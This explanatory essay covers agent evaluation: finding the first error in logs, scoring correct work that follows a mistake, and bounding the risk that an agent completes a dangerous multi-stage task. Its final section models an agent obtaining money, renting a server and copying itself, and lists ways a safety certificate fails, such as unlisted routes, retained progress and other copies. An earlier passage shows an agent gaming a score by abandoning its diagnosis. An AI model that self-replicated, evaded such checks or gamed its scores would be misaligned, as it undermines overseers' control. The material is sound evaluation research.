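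The wrong age remains in the notes, but correcting it wouldn't make the run succeed, because nothing else depends on it. Correcting the diagnosis would probably lead to the right order.

Some failed runs have no decisive error. If the agent had also made a separate mistake and booked the visit for the wrong address, the run would still fail if only the diagnosis or only the address were corrected, so there would be no good way to single out one error as the cause.

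In this run, the *Embodied First Exam* rule would identify the incorrect age as the error because it is the earliest uncorrected mistake, while PACE-Bench's rule would identify the diagnosis because it is the first missing stage. The choice of rule affects the score if the benchmark gives credit for correct work after the identified error.

### Finding the error in a log

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web, inspect sources and write an answer. They collected 2,790 runs and divided each log into spans, or stretches of work with one local aim, such as checking a source. Two language models flagged spans that seemed to contain errors, and two human experts checked these and could add others.

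A span counts as an error if it introduces, relies on or finalises a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affects the path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent recovers from don't count. The first error span is therefore closer to the first mistake that the agent doesn't recover from than to its first mistake.

An error need not make a run fail, since 36.9% of the successful runs also contained an error span. For example, an agent might accept the right answer on weak evidence. Several error spans in one run may not be separate mistakes either, because a span that relies on an earlier wrong claim gets the same label.

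The team then tested whether language models could find these spans in 1,000 of the runs, which averaged 12 spans each. When simply asked to read the log, the models found the first error span in 10% to 16% of runs, depending on the model. Picking a span at random from a 12-span log would be right about 8% of the time.

The paper's own method, DRIFT, raised this to between 20% and 24%. It first lists the agent's claims and the spans where the agent introduces, first relies on and reuses each one. It then checks whether the log supports each claim directly, weakly or not at all, or contradicts it. Finally, it traces the unsupported and contradicted claims through the log and marks the spans where they affect the answer. At the repair desk, it might list "the hose is blocked" as a claim, find no symptom that supports it and trace it to the order that depends on it.

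Even with DRIFT, models miss the first error in at least three-quarters of runs. On the 400 hardest runs, their accuracy was 7% to 12%. They are better at finding error spans in general, with F1 scores of 48 to 55, compared with 22 to 34 for simply reading the log. The models tested include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer ones may do better. Wang and colleagues selected runs whose errors were clear enough to verify, which may have made the test easier than ordinary debugging.

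DRIFT reads the log and never reruns the agent. It can show that an order cites a wrong diagnosis, but the agent might have ordered the same part without that diagnosis.

### Correcting a step and replaying the run

*EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) combines patterns in logs with replays. It starts with logs in which annotators have marked several errors and sorted them into categories, such as formatting errors or failures to handle context. It uses these logs to build a graph in which an arrow from category A to category B means that A may lead to B.

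An arrow first has to pass two tests. When both errors occur in a run, A must usually come first, and B must be more common in runs with A than in runs without it. The second test uses the difference

P(B | A) − P(B | no A)

Two failures with a common cause can satisfy both tests. In the invented table, let A be a failure at stage 1 and B a failure at stage 2. A always comes first, and the difference is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, but correcting A would have no effect on B.

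Hou and colleagues therefore remove arrows that add little to the graph's fit and test the rest with replays. They take runs in which A came before B, and a language model rewrites the faulty step to remove A. The agent's later reasoning is then generated again, while every tool returns the same output as in the original run. One judge checks that A is gone, and another checks whether B still occurs. The effect of the arrow is

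Δ = average of (B in the original run − B in the replay)

where B counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The team keeps the arrow if Δ is above a threshold. Correcting formatting errors, for example, reduced later failures to handle context.

Replaying a run with the early mistake corrected gives better evidence than the order of errors alone. But because the tool outputs stay fixed, a replay can only show effects that pass through the agent's reasoning, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. If a repair-desk agent with a corrected diagnosis ordered a pump instead of a hose, the ordering system would still return the old confirmation for the hose, so the replay would miss much of what a correct diagnosis changes.

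The formula also doesn't compare corrected replays with uncorrected ones. Every run used to test an arrow contains B, so Δ is the share of corrected replays in which B disappears. B may sometimes disappear by chance, since a model often writes something different the second time. If B disappears in 50% of corrected replays but would also disappear in 30% of uncorrected ones, the correction accounts for only 20 percentage points.

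The graph also helps a model find errors. The model lists the errors it sees in a log, and the software then prompts it to look for others that often follow them. On logs of agents answering general research questions, this improved the F1 score for naming error categories in seven of eight comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, which rose from 33.5 to 42.1. Its accuracy at naming both the category and the location of an error rose only from 13.7% to 15.3%.

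Hou and colleagues built the main graph from all the annotated logs, including those they tested it on. When they rebuilt it without the test logs, F1 scores still rose in all four comparisons. But better detection doesn't show that the arrows are causal, because the detection graph includes arrows supported only by correlation. One error can be just as useful for detecting another when the two share a cause as when one directly causes the other. The team reserves the replay-tested arrows for explaining failures.

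A stronger test would restore the whole environment as well as the conversation. At the repair desk, the evaluator could return a failed run to the moment after the diagnosis, change the diagnosis from "hose" to "pump", and let the agent finish 20 times with working tools. Another 20 runs would start from the same point but keep the wrong diagnosis. If 14 corrected runs and 3 uncorrected ones ended with the right part on order, the estimated effect of the correction would be 55 percentage points. If most runs in both groups still booked the visit for the wrong address, the evaluator would have to look for another cause of that failure.

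## How should correct work that follows a mistake be scored?

In the repair-desk run that continues after a wrong diagnosis, the agent finds the right record, diagnoses a blocked hose instead of a seized pump, orders the correct hose for that dishwasher and books a visit to the right address. Four scoring rules give this run four different scores.

| Scoring rule | Stages that earn credit | Score | Question it answers |
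|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | None | 0 | Did the agent do the job? |
| Credit up to the first error | 1 | 1/4 | How far did it get without a mistake? |
| Each stage against the true answer | 1 and 4 | 2/4 | How much of its work is usable? |
| Carried-forward credit | 1, 3 and 4 | 3/4 | How many stages did it do competently, given its own earlier results? |

A developer who wants to know which stage to improve will learn more from carried-forward credit, because it counts only the mistake at stage 2, while scoring against the true answer counts two mistakes.

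The choice of rule also changes the stage rates. In the original table, 18 of the 90 runs that find the record then misdiagnose the fault. Suppose all 18 continue, and 9 of them order the right part for the fault they named. If ordering is scored against the true answer, the agent succeeds in 36 of 90 runs, or 40%. With carried-forward credit, it succeeds in 45 of 90, or 50%, the same rate as in the runs with a correct diagnosis.

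### Error carried forward in exams

Exam boards apply the same idea to students' work. Under the "error carried forward" rule in Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers*, students who get a wrong value and use it in later working can still earn the later marks if that working is correct given the mistake, so they don't lose marks twice for one mistake. The rule covers only marks that the mark scheme labels "e.c.f." The guide also describes method marks that other marks depend on, and a student who misses one of these loses the dependent marks too. Cambridge therefore chooses between the two conventions for each mark.

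Under the "follow through" rule in the International Baccalaureate's *Mathematics applications and interpretation paper 1 HL markscheme* (2023), an examiner can give full marks for a later part of a question if the student correctly uses a wrong answer from an earlier part. Within a single part, work that uses an error can't earn any further accuracy marks, although it can still earn method marks. The same issue arises when an evaluator divides an agent's task into stages. If diagnosing the fault and ordering the part form one stage, an agent that misdiagnoses the fault gets no credit for ordering the hose that matches its diagnosis.

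AQA, an English exam board, likewise wants an error in a structured question "penalised once only". It also advises exam writers to limit the opportunities for errors to carry forward. One way to do this is a "show that" question, which gives the result the student has to derive. A student who can't derive it can still use the given value in later parts, much as an agent can start from a prepared state. Under the International Baccalaureate's rules, a student who ignores the given value and continues with a wrong one gets no follow-through marks.

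### Carried-forward credit for an agent

An evaluator can apply the exam rule to an agent in four steps.

1. Draw the dependencies between stages. At the repair desk, stage 3 uses the diagnosis from stage 2, and stage 4 uses the address from stage 1.
2. For each stage, work out the expected result from the agent's own earlier results. After a diagnosis of a blocked hose, the expected order is a hose.
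3. Charge each error once, at the stage where the agent made it.
4. Mark a later stage "not assessable" if the mistake made it trivial or impossible.

To write this as a formula, let rₖ be the agent's result at stage k. Let Fₖ be the rule that gives the correct result from the task and the earlier results that the stage uses. The expected result is

eₖ = Fₖ(task, the agent's own earlier results)

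Set cₖ to 1 if rₖ matches eₖ and to 0 if it doesn't. Set aₖ to 1 if the stage is assessable and to 0 if it isn't. The carried-forward score is then

C = (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ) ÷ (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

In the run above, all four stages are assessable and the values of c are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so C is 3/4. If the evaluator puts the true earlier results into Fₖ instead of the agent's own, C is 2/4. The formula weights all stages equally, but an evaluator can multiply each value of a by a weight.

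The method works only if the run continues after a failure. The Scottish exam authority's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (SQA, 2024) similarly requires markers to mark all the working that follows an error. The evaluator also needs a rule Fₖ that works for wrong inputs. This is easy at stage 3, where a program can look up the part for any fault in the catalogue. For an open-ended stage, such as writing a repair plan, a judge would have to work out what a good plan looks like for a fault the dishwasher doesn't have, without a prepared reference answer.

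Sometimes an agent makes a mistake and then gets the next stage right. Suppose it diagnoses a faulty pump as a blocked hose but orders a new pump. The order is correct, although it doesn't follow from the diagnosis. International Baccalaureate examiners give marks for a correct answer after an earlier mistake, unless the question told the student to use the earlier result. It makes sense to do the same for an agent, which may have revised its diagnosis after reading the catalogue. But an agent that guesses then has two acceptable answers, the correct one and the one that follows from its mistake, so the evaluator should report how often agents get credit for a correct answer after a mistake.

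### Mistakes that change the difficulty

A wrong diagnosis can make correct ordering easier or impossible. If the agent decides that the dishwasher is merely unplugged, it can "pass" stage 3 by ordering nothing. If it names a component that this dishwasher doesn't have, no correct order exists. Stage 3 can't be assessed in either case.

Exam boards also have rules for such cases. Under the SQA guidance, work after an error earns marks only if it is about as difficult as the intended work. Markers use a double cross-tick for working that the error has "eased". International Baccalaureate examiners can give fewer follow-through marks when an error makes the question much simpler. They withhold the final mark when the error leads to an impossible value, such as a probability greater than 1, and give no follow-through marks when the first answer clearly contradicts the question. For a question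 on the 2023 paper about the area of a region, students can get follow-through credit only if their answer is greater than zero.

Smaller differences in difficulty are harder to handle. If one hose fits every dishwasher in the catalogue but there are five kinds of pump, ordering a hose is easier than ordering a pump. The 9 correct orders after a wrong diagnosis would then be weaker evidence of skill than the 36 after a correct diagnosis. An evaluator can check for this by reporting the two groups separately.

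Exam boards usually give few or no marks for work that an earlier mistake made easier, whereas the formula above leaves the stage out. Suppose an agent finds the record, wrongly declares the dishwasher unplugged, therefore orders no part, and books the visit correctly. Leaving out stage 3 gives a score of 2/3, and counting it as zero gives 2/4. Leaving it out is better for estimating skill, since the agent never attempted to order a part. Counting it as zero is safer when the score is used to rank agents, because otherwise an agent can benefit from avoiding its weakest stage. In either case, the evaluator should publish the number of stages that could not be assessed.

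### Flexible Goal Accuracy

Researchers in dialogue-state tracking have tried to reduce the penalty for inherited errors. A tracker reads a conversation and keeps a running record of what the user wants, such as the name of a hotel and the number of guests. The usual measure, joint goal accuracy, counts a turn as correct only if the whole record is correct. Because the record carries forward, one early mistake can make every later turn count as wrong. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) reports that the record was wrong at the last turn in 642 of 999 test conversations, and that the first error usually came near the beginning.

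Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022) proposed Flexible Goal Accuracy in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking*. It gives each turn one of three scores and averages the scores across turns.

| Record at turn t | Score |
|---|---|
| Completely correct | 1 |
| Wrong because of a new error in this turn | 0 |
| Wrong only because of an earlier error | 1 − exp(−λ(t − s)) |

Here, s is the turn with the most recent new error, and λ controls how quickly the penalty fades. With λ = 0, an inherited error scores 0 and the measure becomes joint goal accuracy. As λ grows, the score for an inherited error approaches 1, so only new errors count. Dey and colleagues describe the penalty as inversely proportional to the distance from the error, but in their formula it shrinks exponentially.

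The paper's worked example has six turns, with new errors in the third and fifth. With λ = 0.5, the turns score 1, 1, 0, 0.39, 0 and 0.39. The exact average is 46.45%, but the paper gives 46.33% because it rounds the turn scores before averaging. Joint goal accuracy would be 33.3%.

Flexible Goal Accuracy resembles carried-forward credit but scores the hose differently. It gives a later turn some credit when the only error is an old mistake still in the record, but a new entry must match the true record, even if it follows from that mistake. If each repair-desk stage is a turn, the hose is therefore a second new error, and the four stages score 1, 0, 0 and 0.39, an average of 35%. Changing λ can move this average between 1/4 and 2/4, but never up to 3/4.

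The penalty also depends on how many stages have passed since the latest error, not on whether the stage being scored depends on the one that failed. The booking does not depend on the diagnosis, yet it scores only 0.39 because it comes one stage after the latest error. If it came ten stages later, the same booking would score 0.99.

Flexible Goal Accuracy, the new measure, changed which of four trackers came first. Trippy had the highest joint goal accuracy, at 53.3% compared with 53.1% for SOM-DST, but SOM-DST led on Flexible Goal Accuracy by 71.0% to 68.7% with λ = 0.5. Dey and colleagues also asked 11 people whether they were satisfied with a tracker's performance in 100 conversations. These ratings had a correlation of 0.37 with Flexible Goal Accuracy and 0.33 with joint goal accuracy. Both correlations are low, and the difference is too small to show that people prefer the new measure.

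In *Granular Change Accuracy*, Aksu and Chen (2024) criticise both measures for giving a turn no credit if it contains one new error, even when everything else in it is right. In one example, a tracker that got five of seven details right scored lower on Flexible Goal Accuracy than a tracker that got only one right. Flexible Goal Accuracy can also be too generous. In a seven-turn conversation, a tracker got the hotel's name right and three later details wrong but still scored 49%, because two turns came before any mistake and three others had only inherited errors.

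Aksu and Chen propose counting changes to the record instead of turns, and counting each mistake only once, when it first appears. This lowers the score for the seven-turn conversation to 31%. But their measure also compares each new entry with the true record, so it would count the wrong diagnosis and the hose as two mistakes. It would give the repair-desk run about 53%. This is slightly more than half because the measure gives a little credit for filling in the right kind of entry.

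### What model graders do with inherited errors

A language model used as a grader may deduct points twice for the same error, even if nobody intended it to. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts score 435 proofs written by language models from 0 to 7. They then built an automatic grader that combined five runs of OpenAI's o3, each with reference solutions and a marking scheme. Its scores were more than one point too high on 10.8% of the proofs and more than one point too low on 12.2%.

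The team read 50 proofs where the grader and the experts had disagreed strongly. Several of the patterns they found involve inherited errors:

- **One flaw counted twice.** A single error can keep a proof from reaching several checkpoints and also trigger a deduction for a major error. A partly correct proof can end up with 0 out of 7.
- **Later steps rejected after a slip.** In one geometry proof, o3 mislabelled a point, and the grader treated all the later relations between angles and lines as unproven.
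- **Abandoned work counted.** DeepSeek-R1 began one proof with wrong equations, started again and produced a valid argument. Human graders mark the final argument, but the automatic grader also penalised the false start.
- **Fatal errors treated as small gaps.** DeepSeek-R1 based another proof on the claim that an expression is never negative, which is false. The grader tended to treat such errors as missing justification and give partial credit, although the whole argument had collapsed.

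Ma and colleagues don't report how often each pattern occurred, so the 12.2% isn't a rate of double penalties. Also, o3 is an old model, and a current one may grade better.

The last pattern shows a limit of carried-forward credit. Correct steps that follow from a false claim don't prove a theorem, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a proof is valid shouldn't credit them. They can still show that the model knows how to carry out the later steps.

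Some double penalties come from the marking scheme. In one of the study's schemes, one lemma (an intermediate result) is worth 2 of the 7 points, and a proof with a flawed lemma can score at most 5. A proof that gets no points for the lemma can't score more than 5 anyway, so the cap doesn't lower its score further. If the scheme instead subtracted 2 points for the flaw, a proof that earned the other 5 points would drop to 3. Evaluators who combine checkpoints with deductions can use caps to avoid penalizing the same mistake twice.

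The instructions given to a model grader also affect its scores. When Ma and colleagues told o3 to follow the marking scheme literally, its scores averaged 0.3 points below the experts'. The average difference almost disappeared when they let it give credit for valid alternatives.

### Four marks out of five, or one?

People also disagree about how to score errors carried forward from earlier steps. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) had models grade handwritten solutions to university physics problems. Most models graded perfect solutions almost exactly as a human marker did, but they were much less accurate on solutions with deliberate mistakes and tended to be slightly too generous.

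In one of these flawed solutions, the student used 0.16 m instead of 0.15 m for the distance between two plates. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a minor slip, carried the error forward and gave 4 out of 5. The human marker gave 1 out of 5 because the wrong distance made both the field strength and the acceleration wrong.

The model may not have been wrong. Under the International Baccalaureate's rule for misread values, a student loses the first mark but keeps any others that the working earns, which could well give 4 out of 5. Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge that another human marker might have used different criteria. They suggest that models could be ready for grading once they differ from human markers about as much as human markers differ from one another.

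A heavier penalty makes sense when a mistake makes the later work easier, as probably happened in another problem in the study. Some models misread a diagram and treated a horizontal force on a slope as if it ran parallel to the slope, and they lost marks for much of the work that followed. A force parallel to the slope doesn't have to be split into components. Under the Scottish rule, the work that the misreading made easier would earn nothing, even if the calculations were correct.

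### Conflicting labels for the same run

Some researchers instruct graders to mark inherited errors as wrong. In *AURORA*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label each step of many mathematical solutions, then used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores reasoning steps to help train or guide another model. They instructed the grader to mark a step wrong if an error in the previous step made it wrong, even if the step's own calculation was correct.

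This is reasonable for training, where rewarding correct work on a false premise could encourage a model to continue with a wrong approach. Tan and colleagues also argue against labelling only the first error. Long solutions often go wrong and then recover, and labels that stop at the first error can't be used to test whether a reward model detects the recovery.

Tchuindjo and Khattab (2026), in *Reasoning-Intensive Regression*, ignore everything after the first error. They wanted to test how well models predict precise numerical scores from text, so they took incorrect mathematical solutions in which the first error was already marked and gave each one the score

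10 × (length of the text before the faulty step + half the length of the faulty step) ÷ total length

If the four repair-desk stages produce equal amounts of text, the run scores 3.75 out of 10. But if finding the record takes 700 of 1,000 characters and the diagnosis takes 100, the run scores 7.5, even though the decisions are the same. Tchuindjo and Khattab use the formula to test the models' predictions. It would be a poor way to grade an agent, because the agent could raise its score by writing more before its first mistake.

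The table applies each convention to the repair-desk run, assuming that the stages are equally long.

| Convention | Record | Diagnosis | Part | Visit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried-forward credit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| AURORA's instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Fraction before the first error | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 38% |
| Flexible Goal Accuracy, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | 35% |
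| Credit up to the first error | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

Neither these scores nor the labels behind them are comparable. If a developer trained a judge on AURORA's labels and then used it to give carried-forward credit, the judge would probably mark the hose order wrong. An evaluator who compared that judge with people using the exam rule would record an error, even though the judge had followed its training.

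A practical solution is to store two verdicts for each stage, one against the true answer and one given the agent's own earlier results.

| Against the true answer | Given the agent's own results | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct work |
| Wrong | Right | Inherited error |
| Right | Wrong | Recovery or luck |
| Wrong | Wrong | New error |

With these verdicts and the final outcome, a reader can calculate all four scores at the start of this section. Proving that the first error caused the later ones also requires replaying the run with that error corrected. Any judge that produces the verdicts needs to be tested specifically on flawed work, where the physics graders did worst.

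### Objections to carried-forward credit

Carried-forward credit can reward an agent for working confidently on a false premise. Suppose two agents wrongly diagnose a blocked hose. One orders a new hose. The other sees in the catalogue that a blocked hose doesn't fit the symptoms, so it asks the customer a question instead of ordering a part. If both book the visit correctly, the first agent scores 3/4 and the second 2/4, although most repair companies would prefer the second agent.

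An evaluator can reduce this problem by marking stage 3 correct if the agent asks a question when the available evidence contradicts its diagnosis. The International Baccalaureate's rule about contradictions also helps. If the customer has written that she replaced the hose last week and that it is clear, the agent had enough information to reject its diagnosis, so ordering another hose should earn no credit.

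Agents might also game the score, especially if developers use it in training. Suppose some faults are so hard that the agent diagnoses only 30% of them, with its usual success rates at the other stages. If it tries its best, its average score on these cases is

(0.9 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.75) ÷ 4 = 61%

If it always says that the dishwasher is unplugged, and the evaluator counts "no part needed" as a correct order, its average rises to

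(0.9 + 0 + 1 + 0.75) ÷ 4 = 66%

The agent scores higher by giving up on the diagnosis. Marking stage 3 as not assessable and leaving it out lowers the second figure to 55%, and counting it as zero lowers it to 41%. Leaving it out doesn't always remove the incentive to give up. If the agent ordered the right part only 10% of the time, it would average 51% by trying its best, so the false diagnosis would still score higher.

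The most serious objection is that carried-forward credit is weak evidence of whether an agent is safe to deploy. Suppose an agent opens the wrong customer's record, diagnoses the fault correctly from the message, orders the right pump and books a visit to the address in the wrong record. It scores 3/4 because the booking counts as correct given the record it opened, but the technician would go to the wrong house. Exam boards can ignore such consequences because nobody acts on a student's answer, but an agent's mistake can affect people even when all its later work is competent.

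These objections are good reasons not to use carried-forward credit as the main result, but it can still help show which skills an agent has, provided that the evaluator always reports it alongside the end-to-end success rate. If the repair-desk agent kept its usual success rate at each stage even after a mistake, it would average 74% in carried-forward credit and succeed in 27% of its runs. Another agent that misdiagnosed every fault but did everything else perfectly would average 75% and never succeed in a run. The second agent may be the better one to develop further because it has only one stage to fix, but a company that needs dishwashers repaired today should choose the first.

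## What do failed stages say about the risk of success over many attempts?

An agent that fails every test run may still succeed if it gets enough attempts. This matters most for dangerous tasks, where a single success could do serious harm. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that prompts designed to make a model misbehave often fail on a single attempt, but repeated attempts can push the success rate close to 100%.

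Agents usually get far fewer attempts in testing than in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a rare behaviour never appears in m tests but appears at least once in N later cases. If it occurs in a share ε of cases, the chance is

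(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 cases, with 40 tests and 5,000 later cases, this is 0.961 × 0.993, or about 95%.

A dangerous task with several stages is harder to complete by luck, because the agent has to pass all of them. How much this reduces the risk over many attempts depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

### A model of repeated attempts

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies what an evaluator can conclude from a "clean sheet", a record with no successes at any milestone. In the paper's model, a deployed agent must pass k milestones in order within a budget of B attempts. Each try at a milestone uses one attempt. After a success, the agent moves to the next milestone. After a failure, a reset rule determines how much progress it loses.

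Suppose an agent has to obtain money, open an account, transfer its files and start a copy of itself on a rented server. If the hosting company keeps the money and closes the account after any mistake, the agent has to start over after every failure. If the money, account and files all survive, the agent only has to repeat the failed stage. The reset rule describes the world in which the agent operates, whereas an evaluator chooses the end rule for a test.

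Let p be the chance of passing each milestone on one attempt. If every failure restarts the task, the agent needs k successes in a row. This streak can begin at any of B − k + 1 points in the budget, and each possible streak has probability pᵏ, so the total risk is at most (B − k + 1)pᵏ. When p is small and B is much larger than k, the risk is about

B × pᵏ

If the agent keeps all its progress, the k successes can fall anywhere in the budget. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose k attempts out of B, so the risk is about

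(B × p)ᵏ ÷ k!

This second approximation also requires B × p to be small. With three milestones, a success rate of 0.001 and 100 attempts, the two results are

- **Full restart:** 100 × 0.001³ = 1 in 10 million
- **All progress kept:** (100 × 0.001)³ ÷ 6 = 1 in 6,000

The risk of success is about 1 in 10.2 million if the agent doesn't keep its progress between attempts and about 1 in 6,650 if it does, so keeping progress makes success more than 1,500 times as likely. Doubling the budget would roughly double the first risk but multiply the second by nearly eight.

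### Four milestones with ten failures each

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know p. Suppose the evaluator tests an agent ten times from a prepared state at the start of each of four milestones, and it fails all 40 tests. If its true success rates are p₁ to p₄, the chance of this record is

(1 − p₁)¹⁰ × (1 − p₂)¹⁰ × (1 − p₃)¹⁰ × (1 − p₄)¹⁰

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues rule out every combination of rates that would produce zero successes less than 2.5% of the time. They then find the largest budget that keeps the risk at or below 1% under every remaining combination.

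| What a failure costs | Largest budget with a risk of at most 1% |
|---|---|
| All progress, by an analytic bound | 169 attempts |
| All progress, by a computer-assisted bound | 185 attempts |
| One attempt, with all progress kept | 10 attempts |

Each result is a certificate, a statement that the risk is below a limit at a given confidence level, here 97.5%. For a limit of 1%, this means that if the true risk were above 1%, the method would wrongly certify the agent at most 2.5% of the time.

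The worst case for the analytic bound is four equal success rates. Solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025 gives p = 8.81%, so an agent with almost a 9% chance of success at every milestone would still be consistent with the record. Under full restart, the risk over B attempts is then at most (B − 3) × 0.0881⁴, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

If the success rates are the same but the agent keeps all its progress between attempts, the risk is 0.8% over 10 attempts and 1.2% over 11. Over 169 attempts, the agent would finish the task more than 99.9% of the time. An evaluator who wrongly assumed full restart could therefore certify a risk of 1% when success was almost certain.

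The calculation depends on analysing all 40 failures together. Ten failures at one milestone rule out only success rates above 31%. Multiplying four such limits gives an upper limit of 0.9% on the chance of success in a single pass through the task, about 150 times the 0.006% from the joint analysis. The limit is higher because it allows for a 31% chance at all four milestones, even though an agent with that chance would almost never fail all 40 tests.

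The analytic bound counts every point where a winning streak could begin, including points where the agent would still be partway through an earlier, unsuccessful streak. A computer search using the exact risk raised the limit from 169 to 185 attempts. At 186 attempts, four equal success rates give a risk slightly above 1%.

An attempt in this model is smaller than a complete trial, which starts at the first milestone and ends at the first failure. A trial that fails at the third milestone uses three attempts. The same record supports a limit of 166 complete trials.

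Extra tests help much more if failures erase progress.

| Failed tests per milestone | Budget under full restart (analytic bound) | Budget with all progress kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of tests roughly halves the highest plausible p. Under full restart, the risk depends on p⁴, so the budget grows by a factor of 11 to 15. With progress kept, the budget is roughly proportional to 1/p, so it only about doubles. With ten tests per milestone, lowering the acceptable risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 reduces the budget to 19 under full restart and 6 with progress kept.

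### Checkpoints and the division of tests

Many tasks lie between these two extremes. A hosting company might cancel a failed file transfer but leave the account open, so the account acts as a checkpoint. Checkpoints divide the task into segments, and a failure sends the agent back to the start of its current segment. To finish the task, the agent must get through each segment once without a failure.

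Suppose an agent must pass four milestones, the first three in one segment and the fourth in another, and it passes each milestone 1% of the time. The first segment takes about a million attempts on average, and the second takes about 100. With a budget of 10,000 attempts, the agent has only about a 1% chance of finishing the first segment, but it would almost certainly finish the second if it got that far. The first segment provides nearly all the protection, so the evaluator should divide most of the tests equally among its three milestones and run very few on the fourth.

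Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove a general version of this result for large budgets and rare successes. The most efficient plan gives equal shares of the tests to all milestones in segments that the agent would rarely finish within the budget, and almost none to milestones in segments it would nearly always finish. Every milestone therefore gets an equal share under full restart or when all progress is kept. Segments that take about as long as the budget fall in between. In one example with a segment of three milestones and a segment of one, the single milestone should get about half as many tests as each of the others.

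Checkpoints also change how many tests an evaluator needs. With four milestones and a fixed, small risk limit, allowing 16 times as many attempts requires about twice as many tests if the agent restarts from the beginning after each failure, four times as many with one checkpoint halfway, and 16 times as many if the agent keeps all its progress. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed tests under full restart and 16 million with all progress kept. Running 16 million tests is impractical for most agent tasks, so limiting the progress an agent keeps after a failure may be more practical than testing more.

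Steps that always succeed can slightly reduce the number of tests required, because a later failure wastes the attempts used on them. In an example with six steps, three of which always succeed, and a budget of 100 attempts, the number fell from 78 to 63.

The evaluator must choose the milestones and the number of tests before seeing any results. Picking the most favourable segment afterwards invalidates the confidence level unless the calculation accounts for that choice.

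### What the calculation assumes

The certificate applies to a deployed agent only if three conditions hold.

1. The agent passes every milestone in order, with no alternative route, and a failure erases as much progress as the reset rule specifies.
2. Every attempt counts towards the budget.
3. After every possible history, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than its success rate in the tests.

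The agent may still adapt, keep notes or take advice from a user, as long as none of this raises its chances of success above the tested rates. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term "transport assumption" for the idea that success rates in deployment are no higher than those measured in tests from prepared states.

An unlisted route can easily invalidate the certificate. If such a route worked once in 1,000 attempts, the agent would have a 16% chance of succeeding by it within 169 attempts. Forty tests of the listed milestones would probably not reveal it. Højmark and colleagues found that unlisted routes are common on some tasks.

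Learning can break the third condition. An agent that remembers which hosting companies rejected it may have a much better chance on its tenth attempt than on its first. But *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small language models tended to repeat a tool call they had just seen fail. The certificate would be too cautious for such an agent, but an evaluator can't count on a more capable agent repeating its mistakes.

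### A hidden factor shared by several stages

An upper limit on the agent's average success rate isn't enough to limit the risk of success over many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show this with two milestones, a budget of two attempts and an agent that keeps its progress. Suppose a leaked administrator password makes every attempt succeed in 1% of deployments, while every attempt fails in the other 99%. An evaluator who tests either milestone in fresh deployments will find an average success rate of 1%.

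If the two stages were independent, the agent would pass both in 0.01² of deployments, or 1 in 10,000. The true figure is 1 in 100, because the same password works at both stages. The third condition fails here because an agent that has passed the first milestone is certain to pass the second.

The same problem could affect the four-milestone record. Suppose the hidden factor were present in 8.81% of deployments. There would still be a 2.5% chance that forty tests in separate deployments all failed. But the agent would finish the task within four attempts in 8.81% of deployments, far above the certified 1%.

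A hidden factor can raise or lower the risk. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that a factor shared by several trials makes it more likely that all of them succeed, but less likely that at least one does. If complete trials succeed 1% of the time and are independent, 100 trials have a 63% chance of at least one success. If 1% of deployments always succeed and the rest never do, the chance stays at 1%. Shared factors therefore help an agent pass several stages in a row, but make repeated trials less useful to it.

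As a simple check, the paper suggests comparing how often every trial in a group succeeds with what the average success rate would predict if trials were independent. If half of all trials succeed, both trials in a pair should succeed 25% of the time. A figure of 45% would suggest a shared cause. The check is useless when no trial succeeds, because both numbers are zero, so the evaluator would need an easier version of the task that the agent sometimes completes.

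Results from coding agents suggest that shared difficulty can be substantial. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models attempted 280 chains of 20 requests each. On the first attempt, all ten models failed 44 of the chains, and all ten completed another 46. If the models had failed independently, the expected counts would have been 0.2 and 0.3. This is evidence that difficulty is shared across models, not that a hidden factor affects all the stages of one agent's deployment. However, an unusually easy environment could similarly help an agent at every stage.

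### Which assumptions can an evaluator test?

| Assumption | What an evaluator can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Failure erases progress | Check whether accounts, files and notes survive, or delete them | Whether the agent saved anything elsewhere |
| The agent has at most B attempts | Log attempts and enforce a limit | Whether other copies are making attempts |
| No alternative routes or skipped milestones | Run the whole task and search for other routes | Whether an undiscovered route exists |
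| No history raises the success rate | Start tests with notes from earlier attempts | The effect of untested histories |

The operator can make the first two assumptions more plausible by controlling the environment. A single success by another route would disprove the third, but repeated failures can't prove it. The fourth is the hardest to justify, because the calculation requires the ceiling to hold after every possible history, and there are far too many histories to test.

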